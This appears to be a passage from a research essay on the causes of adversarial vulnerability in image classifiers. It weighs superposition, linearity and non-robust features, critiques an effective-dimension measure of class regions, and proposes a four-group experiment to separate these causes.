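Changing the sparsity of a classifier's data also changes the task. In a toy task with 90 classes, one input per class, and active values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the largest and second-largest of $n$ active inputs is $1/(n+1)$. This gap falls from about 0.33 with two active inputs to 0.10 with nine. Denser data therefore contain more examples where the top two values are close, and these are easy to flip in any network. The chance that an active input belongs to the true class also falls, from one in two to one in nine. A supporter of non-robust features could therefore say that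 sparsity had made the features more useful.

Both problems disappear if the class inputs stay the same and only the background changes. Each network would have to classify examples from 10 class inputs and also rebuild 90 background inputs, with everything passing through 20 dimensions. The experimenter would vary how often the background inputs are active from one network to the next, then attack all the networks on the same test set. They should all classify that set about equally well, since some of them would be seeing unfamiliar backgrounds. If interference causes the vulnerability, the class decision should become easier to attack as the background gets sparser, because the network would store more background features and their directions would start to overlap with those of the classes. Linearity and non-robust features give no reason to expect this.

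The number of input dimensions has to stay fixed because it may cause vulnerability by itself. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews theorems on this point. One shows that when the data lie on concentric spheres in high dimensions, even the best possible classifier has adversarial examples. Another shows that adversarial examples aren't inevitable when each class fills a small enough part of the input space.

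### The dimension of class regions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the relevant dimension is that of the region of image space a network confidently assigns to a class. If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, every dog image will be close to it.

To explore a region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident in the chosen class. They repeat this many times and calculate an effective dimension from the variances $\lambda_j$ of the resulting pictures along their main directions:

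$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Four equal variances give an effective dimension of 4, while variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.9. Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class have an effective dimension of about 10. The regions of an ordinary network have an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while those of the most robust networks have one of about 250. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as the dimension fell, and ImageNet models showed the same trend. In the most robust networks, some of the lowest-dimensional regions produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer.

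The correlation is striking, but the sampling method may produce much of it. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify a noise image as a cat, the samples will still be almost pure noise and will vary in almost every direction. The variances for ordinary networks cluster around 0.1, close to the 0.083 of the starting noise. CLIP's regions also had about the same dimension for a string of gibberish as for real descriptions, as expected if the samples kept most of their original noise. A high effective dimension may therefore be another sign that the network is easy to fool, rather than the cause of its vulnerability.

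The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Their confidence on test pictures they classify correctly is typically 60 to 70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%.

A classifier can be robust even when its class regions are large, so dimension alone can't show whether a network is robust. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for black and white half-images assigns each class half of the whole picture space, so both regions have nearly the full 10,000 effective dimensions. A noise picture is typically about 0.3 from the boundary in ℓ2 distance, but a real one is about 35 away. This example may be unusual, since Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from noise and from natural pictures were strongly correlated across their networks.

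They also argue that non-robust features can't explain why robust networks compress whole class regions. But a network that stops using brittle patterns would need larger changes to a noise image before classifying it as a cat, so less of the noise would remain in the samples. Interference and linearity could explain the lower dimension in a similar way. Dimension would be more useful as an added outcome in the other experiments, where researchers could see whether it changes before vulnerability does or only at the same time.

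### The most informative experiment

The most informative experiment would remove non-robust features and superposition, both separately and together. It needs four groups of networks. Two would be trained on the original images and two on images rebuilt to remove non-robust features. In each pair, one group would have layers narrow enough to cause superposition, and the other would have layers wide enough to avoid it.

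We can work out what to look for with a simple model in which real evidence contributes a component of length 0.5 to the gradient of the score gap, and brittle patterns and overlap, if present, each contribute a component of length 1. The components are all at right angles to each other. If score gaps on clean pictures stay the same, these are the ℓ2 changes needed to flip an answer, relative to the first column.

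| Cause of the vulnerability | Original, crowded | Original, roomy | Rebuilt, crowded | Rebuilt, roomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle patterns only | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Overlap only | 1 | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Both | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both causes contribute, removing either one helps only a little, but removing both triples the change an attacker needs. If robustness doesn't change in any group, that would suggest the sensitivity comes from something else, perhaps the near-linear behaviour that networks have before training. This experiment could estimate how much each cause contributes, while the others can only show that a cause exists. Relabelling in a synthetic task would take fewer resources and is worth doing first, but it would change the interpretation of only one piece of evidence.

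The main obstacle is that nobody can yet guarantee that every layer of a photograph classifier has enough room for its features, or that rebuilt pictures contain no non-robust features. Researchers could first rehearse on the toy classifier by adding one extra input per class, set to 0.05 for the true class and zero for the rest. These inputs would predict the label perfectly, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 could make them indicate another class without affecting the evidence that defines the true class. Researchers could then remove the extra inputs, widen the layer, do both or do neither, and would know exactly which causes remained in each group. If the four groups didn't show the expected pattern, the same experiment on photographs would be very hard to interpret.
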